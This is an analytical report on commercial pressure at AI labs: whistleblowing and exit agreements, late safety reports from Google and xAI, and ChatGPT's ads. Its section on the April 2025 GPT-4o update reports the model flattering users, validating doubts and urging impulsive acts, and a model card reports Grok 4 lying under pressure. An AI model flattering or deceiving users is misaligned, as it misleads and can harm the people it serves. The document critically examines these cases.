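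*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, of whom five had publicly reported being released. Its list included people in senior posts at government AI institutes and testing organisations, although several replied that they had never signed. It is uncertain how much criticism the agreements prevented. A former employee who had signed and later worked with the testing group METR said that the financial penalty had never influenced any decision. This person said the stronger restraints were ordinary confidentiality agreements, the labs' power to make life harder for critics' colleagues, and researchers' wish to appear neutral.

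The agreements also made a former employee's silence a less reliable sign that they had no concerns. Suppose that 100 people leave a company and 20 of them have serious concerns about safety. If half of those 20 feel free to speak, 90 people stay silent, and 10 of them, or 11 percent, are worried. If the agreement leaves just one of the 20 willing to speak, 19 of the 99 silent people are worried, or 19 percent. That is close to the 20 percent among everyone who left, so an outsider learns almost nothing from their silence.

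### Jan Leike and the right to warn

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the same month. He and Ilya Sutskever had led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get enough compute for its research. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his charge that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team.

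Leike's complaint about compute fits Gan's account of how labs divide it. Leike led the team, so he knew how much it had asked for and how much it received. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but OpenAI could have answered the complaint by publishing the figures.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special governance structures would not change this. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law was too narrow, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. They asked companies to accept four principles:

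1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
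4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth demand is the most contentious, since any company needs to keep some things private. Saunders, who signed the letter, answers part of this objection in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from the wider category of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. For example, an employee could reveal that a company had skipped a test without revealing how to build the model.

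Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee of any lab to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

Few specific allegations came with the letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one from Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the letter, in an accompanying news article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later acknowledged that Bing had tried out an early version without the required review. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers might explain why they offered so little detail. The Bing case is a reason to take a specific claim seriously even when the company initially denies it.

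### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in 2026 and resigned on September 8 of that year. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, AI that surpasses people.

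Coxon criticised the two companies for different things. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic itself uses this argument to justify competing at the frontier, but Coxon had come to see it as a reason to leave. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he considered Anthropic's safety efforts genuine but thought no company could responsibly build superintelligence without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

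The next day he explained his finances to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He left Anthropic with no shares because he had worked there for four months and none vested before six. He still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that progress toward one was not clearly on track (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Alignment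 means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. He rated the danger from current models as low.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote more directly about money in a post he made in a personal capacity. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that in his experience, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". On September 13, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

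Critics objected mainly to the lack of detail in Coxon's claims. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he had offered no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring a warning and no project that anyone could stop. The journalist Ian Krietzberg wrote that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices.

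Others questioned his experience and motives. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) pointed out that he had spent only months at Anthropic and had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo replied that people who leave with a message often arrange press coverage beforehand. The same post cited a report that Coxon had joined only in July, though he had told Mills he had worked there for four months. If the report was right, he was about four months from vesting rather than two.

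### When an insider's word counts as evidence

The evidence for Coxon's claims varies. He said that people building AI privately fear it could kill everyone, and colleagues who still worked at Anthropic confirmed this under their own names. He gave reasons, but no new facts, for his judgement that both companies were behaving irresponsibly. His warning that corners would be cut was a prediction, and he said he had not yet seen this happen at Anthropic. Because that admission weakened his own case, it makes the rest of his account more believable.

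The warning drew more than 100 million views. Leike's post, with a similar message from someone much more senior, had drawn about 6 million. Lichtenberg points to work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence that the warning is true.

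The money a speaker gives up is better evidence, at least of sincerity. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though this put his vested equity at risk. That would have been expensive for an insincere critic to copy. Coxon gave up shares he had not yet earned, which is usually a smaller sacrifice, but the timing made it larger. Suppose a researcher has a $4 million share grant that vests evenly over four years, with the first instalment due after six months. Leaving after four months means losing $500,000 that two more months of work would have secured. Anthropic was also about to go public. The sacrifice suggests that Coxon believed what he wrote, though he could still have misjudged the danger.

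Forlini thought that giving up the shares protected Coxon from the charge of profiting from Anthropic's listing. He was right about that, but Coxon's OpenAI equity still gave him a financial interest in the companies' rivalry, since damage to Anthropic might help OpenAI a little. Much of what he said worked against that interest, because he attacked both companies and accused OpenAI's staff of understanding the stakes less well than Anthropic's. He also gained public attention that could help his career, and he told an interviewer that he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditing organisation.

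What speakers could see from their jobs matters as much as their motives. Leike could see how much compute his team received. A pretraining researcher learns how fast models are improving and how colleagues talk about the race, but may never attend the meeting where people decide whether a model is safe to release. Coxon's account is therefore good evidence about the mood among researchers and weaker evidence about how Anthropic's leaders weigh revenue against testing. Marks and Hubinger had a closer view of safety work, and they had reason to avoid embarrassing an employer preparing to sell shares. Admitting that there is no plan to control a product is poor advertising for it, which weakens the claim by some sceptics that talk of extinction is a way of making the product sound powerful.

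People who resign in public are also an unusual group. Employees who think their company is careful enough rarely announce it, and worried employees may stay because they need the salary, are waiting for shares to vest or hope to do more good from inside. A handful of resignations therefore cannot show how common a concern is, and a large signed statement is better evidence. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. Signing a letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but the number of signatures shows that such worries extend well beyond those who leave.

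Anthropic's staff were willing to speak under their own names, unlike the anonymous OpenAI signatories of 2024. This shows that they could openly discuss extinction, a danger their company also acknowledges, but not that they could safely publish an internal dispute about a profitable release. One commenter on the OpenAI agreements described a way to test this, in which a company would mark specific promises, such as a promise to pause development at a certain level of danger, and employees could anonymously attach public corrections.

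### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly meets the letter's demands. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious risks, and from using contracts to keep them quiet. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's rules for frontier developers. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

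An employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the concern. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

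SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors, most engineers and probably a pretraining researcher such as Coxon. They also do not cover disclosures to journalists or the public. Older California law protects employees more broadly when they report suspected illegal conduct, but reports about a lawful decision to shorten testing for commercial reasons might fall outside both laws. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a safety employee has a stronger claim to protection when reporting that the company skipped a test it promised in its framework.

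A federal bill would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. It would protect employees and contractors across the country who tell federal authorities, Congress or their employer about violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They could not sign this protection away. The Senate bill was still in committee at the end of 2025. In September 2026 The Straits Times noted that federal law did not regulate AI models, so employees elsewhere in the country had few AI-specific violations to report under ordinary whistleblower law. The federal bill would mainly protect reports to officials and employers, so it would offer little protection to someone who, like Coxon, took a general warning straight to the public.

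## Late and missing safety reports at Google and xAI

Labs normally publish a safety report, also called a model card or system card, when they release a model. Most people outside the lab learn from this report how the lab tested the model. The report takes time to write, so delaying a release until it is ready can be expensive. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in March 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 without one in July.

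### The Seoul commitments

Google and xAI had both promised to be open about their testing. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, they were among 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as the UK government announced. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model, publicly report its capabilities and limitations, and explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks. Each was also to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

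The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. A company may withhold details of how it carries them out if publishing would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company decides this itself, so it has a conflict of interest whenever the information could hurt its sales.

Google had made a more specific promise at the White House in July 2023. For every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, it would publish a report that included any results of dangerous-capability tests it could responsibly disclose. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google advertised as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

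### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Most of the dates below come from an August 2025 article in TIME.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental", without a safety report |
| April 2 | 8 | A spokesperson tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming" |
| April 16 | 22 | Google publishes a short model card |
| April 28 | 34 | Google adds a 17-page document with results on dangerous capabilities |
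| June 27 | 94 | Google updates the card, around the time it publishes a longer report |
| August 29 | 157 | British parliamentarians publish their letter of complaint |

Google's first card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), gave results on a dozen capability benchmarks, most of them next to competitors' scores. It gave much less detail on safety. Automated tests showed small improvements over an older Gemini model, such as a 3.6 percent drop in content policy violations in text. Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused too many harmless requests and sounded "preachy". It said it had also run the tests in its safety framework, which cover severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but it gave no results and named no outside testers. Twelve days later, it reported that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous progress in areas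 including hacking.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested two explanations for the gap. Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or it might have had a policy of withholding results until the model reached all users. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The company said it had tested the model before release.

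Google's explanation was closer to Bankston's second. On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said the model was an experimental release, and that Google would let people try it in a limited way, improve it with their feedback and publish a card when it launched the finished product. A small trial can be a sensible precaution, because it reveals problems while few people are exposed. But days earlier Google had given the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. It wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

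A company could also use the experimental label as a reason to publish nothing. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, an earlier model, and explains in a footnote that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

Google came closest to giving a commercial reason in its post on X, but that post was about the release, not the missing report. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that the pressure on companies to be first had grown, which is plausible, but she was not describing anything she had seen inside Google. The better evidence for competitive pressure is that other labs did much the same. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. It published no report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Critics found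 Meta's card for Llama 4 as thin as Google's.

How much Google gained by not waiting depends on which account is true. If it had finished its tests by March 25, it could have published a summary that day at almost no cost, and the delay suggests that the report had low priority. If the results were not ready, waiting for them would have been expensive, since 34 days of revenue come to about $1.3 billion for the hypothetical model in the earlier example, which brings in $3.4 billion a quarter.

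### The parliamentarians' letter

On August 29 a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, of "a troubling breach of trust". The activist group PauseAI organised their letter to the lab's chief executive (PauseAI UK, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). The signatories demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

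Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, and that AISI had received it only after its release on March 25.

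The Seoul text only weakly supports the complaint about lateness, because it sets no deadline for a report. The complaint about outside testers is stronger. In April, journalists asked Google whether the British or American government institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer. A yes or no would have taken almost no time and revealed no trade secret or dangerous method. The eventual answer was awkward for Google, because AISI's findings had come too late to influence the decision to release the model. Google was also not candid, because it answered five months late and in response to a public complaint.

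### Grok 4

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, in time for the French summit. But the draft "largely consisted of placeholders", according to the newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed.

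Two months later xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report, despite Musk's long-standing warnings that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but did not release the results, according to KnowTechie. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic safety researcher who later wrote about commercial pressure on labs, called the launch "reckless", Futurism reported. A safety researcher at OpenAI made a similar complaint. Both men worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could check that xAI had not published a report.

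On August 20, about six weeks after the launch, xAI (2025) published a full Risk Management Framework and the missing report, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The model card included results that would have mattered to the public in July. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 answered 60 to 71 percent of questions correctly, depending on the version, while human experts averaged 22 percent. It also beat experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. xAI called biology "the area of highest concern" and said it had installed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. With these safeguards, it judged the overall risk to be low.

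These tests measure knowledge, so a high score does not show that the model could help someone make a weapon. The filters could still be important, but xAI did not say when it installed them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were in place during the model's first six weeks.

xAI's report was late by only about a week more than Google's 17-page document, and it was franker than Google's first card. It included another unflattering result, that Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs in 43 percent of cases in a test that pressed it to lie. xAI did worse on its framework, for which it had set a date and then missed it by more than three months.

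### Reporting on newer models

Google's reporting improved. In November 2025 it published the Gemini 3 Pro model card and a separate document on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). On October 13, 2026, it released Gemini 4 Argon to the public, along with the model card and a post about safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. Google had said nothing about independent testing in April 2025.

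In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, its slower and more thorough reasoning system, and said that tests of the earlier model still applied. When the newsletter asked again, Google added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, people had used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google pointed them to a report on its predecessor.

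Timely safety reports matter more as releases speed up. Google released four of its smaller Flash models within 106 days in 2026, as Shao (2026) reported in Fortune, and the last two came 23 and 20 days after their predecessors. At that pace, a report that took 34 days would have described a model that Google had already replaced. Shao also reported repeated delays to Google's flagship model that year. Those delays do not by themselves show caution, because companies also hold back models that are not yet good enough to sell.

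xAI's record is less steady. At the end of 2025 xAI (2025) replaced its framework with one written to comply with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such policies. In April 2026 it published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation. A revised framework took effect on June 30. Nine days later the company launched Grok 4.5 without a model card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. This comes from a single small news site, and xAI may have published a card later. If the report is right, xAI repeated the Grok 4 lapse a year later, under a newer and more detailed policy.

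### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind has long been part of a much larger company, and xAI became part of one in February 2026, when SpaceX acquired it. SpaceX listed its shares in June. A listed company must warn investors about serious risks, but those warnings cover the whole business, which at SpaceX also includes rocket launches and satellite internet.

Suppose holding back a model costs a lab $1 billion in a quarter. If the lab is a separate company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, as Anthropic had in late 2026, it loses about 6 percent of its revenue and has to explain the loss to investors. If the lab is part of a group with $100 billion in quarterly revenue, the same loss is 1 percent, and ordinary changes in the group's other businesses could hide it.

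The group may not even be able to measure the loss. Gemini is part of Google's search engine, cloud services and subscriptions, so nobody can say exactly how much of their revenue it earns. Park says more than 95 percent of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from renting chips to Google and Anthropic, although the article seems to apply this figure to the whole company, which is implausible. If the figure is roughly right for the AI business, Grok earns very little, and xAI would be hurrying to catch up with competitors rather than to protect existing sales. Separate accounts for Gemini and Grok would show how much each earns.

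A company that discloses less is not necessarily under more commercial pressure. A company with other profitable businesses can afford a delay more easily than a lab that has to keep raising money, and it has a reputation beyond AI to protect. But outsiders can only guess how much it gave up by waiting or gained by not waiting.

### What companies choose to study and publish

Companies also decide which risks to study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used an AI model to identify the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for words linked to risks that appear once people use a product, such as misinformation,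 persuasion, medical and financial uses, false answers and copyright. When several institutions wrote a paper together, each received a share of the credit.

Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with these risks, compared with 6 percent of the universities' papers. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have reason to avoid publishing findings that could put off customers, attract regulation or help someone sue them. Outsiders can't easily do this research themselves, because only the companies have records of how people use their products.

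The difference of two percentage points is weak evidence for this explanation, since universities sell no chatbots and also largely neglected these risks. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16 percent compared with 12 percent for universities. The individual topics are more informative. Misinformation accounted for about 0.5 percent of company papers and 1.5 percent of university papers, while the share on false answers and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, was about twice as high for companies as for universities. This pattern fits the idea that commercial incentives guided the choice of topics. But persuasion, flattery and addiction, which could be commercially awkward, made up about 0.4 percent of both groups' papers. The study also left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, where the companies report some of this work, and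 its keyword search would miss papers that use other words.

A company may also do the research but not publish the results. If every lab's models share a flaw, the first lab to publish it gets the bad headlines. A lab that finds a way to make its models more reliable can profit from it for longer by keeping the method secret, which leaves other labs' models less safe. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite press reports that it may be publishing less on purpose, for competitive reasons. They add that the lab had also taken on building Gemini, which would leave its researchers less time to write papers. Their count covers all research on generative AI, so it does not show that the lab held back safety findings in particular.

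Many findings probably go unpublished for duller reasons. Preparing a paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next problem, and some results are too minor to be worth the effort. Publishing others would help attackers. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider similar reasons for withholding information about models that labs use for their own research in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They accept that disclosure can expose trade secrets, help people evade safeguards and take a lot of work. For most of these problems, they propose that labs publish a summary, wait a short time before releasing sensitive details, or give the details only to regulators and auditors bound to secrecy. They concede that none of this fully protects a company whose practices would look bad to the regulator.

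## ChatGPT's flattering update and the arrival of advertising

Flattery, which Strauss and colleagues found researchers had largely neglected, became an urgent problem for OpenAI in April 2025. On April 24 and 25 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

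AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. It can be dangerous as well as annoying. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI first explained the episode on April 29 in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later it published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

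In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt and OpenAI scores them on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behavior depends on how heavily OpenAI weights each signal. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

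A company can end up training a model to flatter people, without anyone having chosen that goal, by giving more weight to user approval. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries 10 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The change happens when approval's weight passes one third.

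### The decision to release

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged flattery, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version, known internally as HH, to a small number of users to compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

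OpenAI wrote that the model's behaviour had "felt" slightly off to some of its expert testers, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told the Times about a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal test finding, but OpenAI's version makes the warning sound vaguer.

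OpenAI wrote that it "decided to launch the model due to the positive signals from the users", and called the decision "the wrong call". It did not name who made it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but this doesn't establish that he overruled the testers himself.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

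The late-March version that OpenAI went back to also flattered users. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. But OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

### What OpenAI left out

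OpenAI's second account was unusually specific for a company describing its own mistake. OpenAI admitted that it had put user approval above its testers' doubts, lacked an obvious test and told users too little about the update. It promised to block future launches over similar problems even when A/B tests looked good. The explanation came quickly, but only after a public outcry, so it does not fully meet the standard of candour.

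Neither account mentioned growth targets. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but did not say how much they mattered. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success by April 2025. If OpenAI was judging updates partly by return visits, a test for sycophancy would fix only part of the problem, because an update could pass it and still have other model behaviors that keep people coming back.

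The clearest evidence of a growth target comes from October 2025, six months later, when Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer model was not connecting with users. His message, which four employees described to the Times, linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The message shows that OpenAI had a growth target in October, but not that such a target was the deciding factor in the April launch.

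OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company watches whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. People do return to tools that work, but they may also return for flattery, and the return rate can't be used to tell the two apart. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, but it makes heavy use a poor sign that people are benefiting.

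Holding back HH would probably have lost OpenAI little revenue, because users already had a working model. OpenAI still gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts, so commercial metrics can shape a decision even when little revenue is at stake.

### From last resort to a $3 billion business

ChatGPT had no ads at the time of the update. In May 2024, Altman had called advertising a "last resort" and said combining it with AI was "uniquely unsettling", according to Storyboard18, a trade publication. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States. Altman cited the cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who would rather not pay.

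He had not promised to avoid advertising forever. OpenAI was also fairly candid, telling users about the ads more than three weeks before they appeared and giving a financial reason, though it emphasized access more. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quoted the finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that OpenAI's mission was not only for people "who can pay". Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) connected the plan to OpenAI's wish for more varied revenue before a possible share offering. Both motives can be real, since free users are expensive to serve.

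The ads started on February 9, 2026, for logged-in American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. By March 26 they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to PPC Land, which covers digital marketing. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the rate had reached $1 billion by August 31. In October the company extended ads to 89 countries, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly users.

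In early December, Friar put the annualized rate of ChatGPT's ad revenue at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping, and $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). The lower figure, about 4 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the time, is probably a better guide to an ordinary month.

### The limits OpenAI set on its ads

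OpenAI published its rules with the January announcement, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate.
- Advertisers cannot see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalised ads, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads altogether.
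- OpenAI does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and puts users' trust and experience before revenue.

During the test, it also barred ads from accounts it believed belonged to people under 18 and from conversations about sensitive topics such as health and politics.

The system's design partly supports the first rule. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model reads the conversation to work out what the user wants, and that the system then runs an auction among advertisers. A separate system writes the answer, according to *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026). This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to change a particular reply. But the people who train the answering model still work for a company that earns more when people use the model more. Outsiders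 could compare answers to the same questions on plans with and without ads, but they would miss any change that OpenAI made to both.

OpenAI's rule on time spent doesn't cover the number of people who use ChatGPT each day, which the company was trying to raise in October 2025. If each visit shows one ad, a person who visits five days a week instead of four sees 25 percent more ads, even if no visit gets longer. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise and still have a strong financial reason to make ChatGPT habit-forming.

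OpenAI loosened some of its first limits on advertising within months. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that by May advertisers in the United States could also reach people who had not logged in. In February OpenAI had said it would choose the ad most relevant to the conversation. By August advertisers in most campaigns paid for clicks or aimed for outcomes such as sales, and the company planned "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. None of this breaks the promise about answers, though ads that look more like conversation would be harder to tell apart from answers. OpenAI said its measures of users' trust had remained strong, but gave no figures.

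### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the ads began, according to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026). Two days later she explained her reasons in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

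Hitzig warned that using what people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs to sell ads could lead to manipulation. She called these conversations "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She accepted that AI models are expensive to run and did not object to advertising in itself (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026)), but she did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises (The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*).

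Unlike the researchers who resigned over extinction risk, she was criticising a product that anyone could examine. Her work on pricing also gave her some knowledge of how OpenAI thinks about revenue. But her main claim was a prediction about how the company would behave once it depended on advertising. The changes since February show that its ad business can expand quickly, but they do not show that it has let advertisers influence answers.

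### Anthropic's promise to carry no ads

On February 4, 2026, five days before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic promised in a post called *Claude is a space to think* that its chatbot would stay free of ads. It argued that ads would give a company an incentive to prolong conversations when a short answer might serve the user better, and said it would explain why if it ever changed the policy. It then ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked advertising in chatbots. Altman called them dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out the kind of ads they showed.

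Anthropic's argument about incentives is sound, and the problem it raises is much like the one with measuring return visits. But the promise also suits Anthropic's business, because the developers and companies that bring in much of its revenue don't much want ads beside their confidential work.

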